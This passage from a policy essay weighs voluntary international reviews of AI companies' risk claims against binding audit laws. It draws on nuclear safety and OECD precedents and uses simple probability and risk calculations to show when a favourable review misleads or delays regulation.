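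Secrets are a bigger obstacle. The company could redact the public report but let officials from at least two governments read the full version and state publicly whether the redacted evidence supports the conclusions. The company's government might object to showing foreign officials how the company's best models work, so the first reviews would probably involve only allies.

If the company refused a review, the organisers would publish its refusal. That is a weak penalty. Governments could strengthen it by declining to buy the company's products, but the review would then no longer be entirely voluntary.

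### A first stage or a false assurance

Supporters of a voluntary start can argue that reviewers need practice before a law can rely on them. Belfield's plan begins with joint testing by government institutes and adds inspections later, and he expects each step to create pressure for the next. The EU's 2009 nuclear safety directive offers some support for that expectation, and the OECD's anti-bribery reviews also became more demanding in later phases.

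The Convention on Nuclear Safety still has no penalties after thirty years, which suggests that the next step may never come. Cotra has a more basic worry, that talk of auditing AI companies puts "the cart before the horse", because companies do not yet make standard claims about risk that an auditor could verify.

A favourable review can also reassure people more than it should, as Japan's did in 2007. Suppose that when AI companies claim a model's risk is low, they are wrong one time in five. Suppose also that a light review, based on the company's own report, catches 20 percent of the wrong claims, a deep review catches 60 percent, and neither rejects a correct claim. After a favourable light review, the chance that the claim is wrong falls only from 20 percent to 17 percent (0.16/0.96). After a favourable deep review, it falls to 9 percent (0.08/0.88).

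Whether a voluntary review does more good than harm then depends on how long it delays binding rules. Suppose a law would halve the yearly risk starting in two years, and voluntary review would cut the risk by 10 percent starting now and continuing under the law. With the law alone, the total risk over five years would be 2 + 3 × 0.5 = 3.5 times the original yearly risk. Adding the review would reduce this total to 3.15, but each year it delayed the law would add 0.45. The review would therefore do net harm if it delayed the law by more than about nine months.

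No one has measured how long voluntary reviews delay laws, in nuclear safety or in AI. Lawmakers can limit this risk by first setting a date for the binding rule, as Illinois has done. Voluntary reviews in 2027 could then test the methods that auditors will need, and a favourable result would not by itself postpone the audits.
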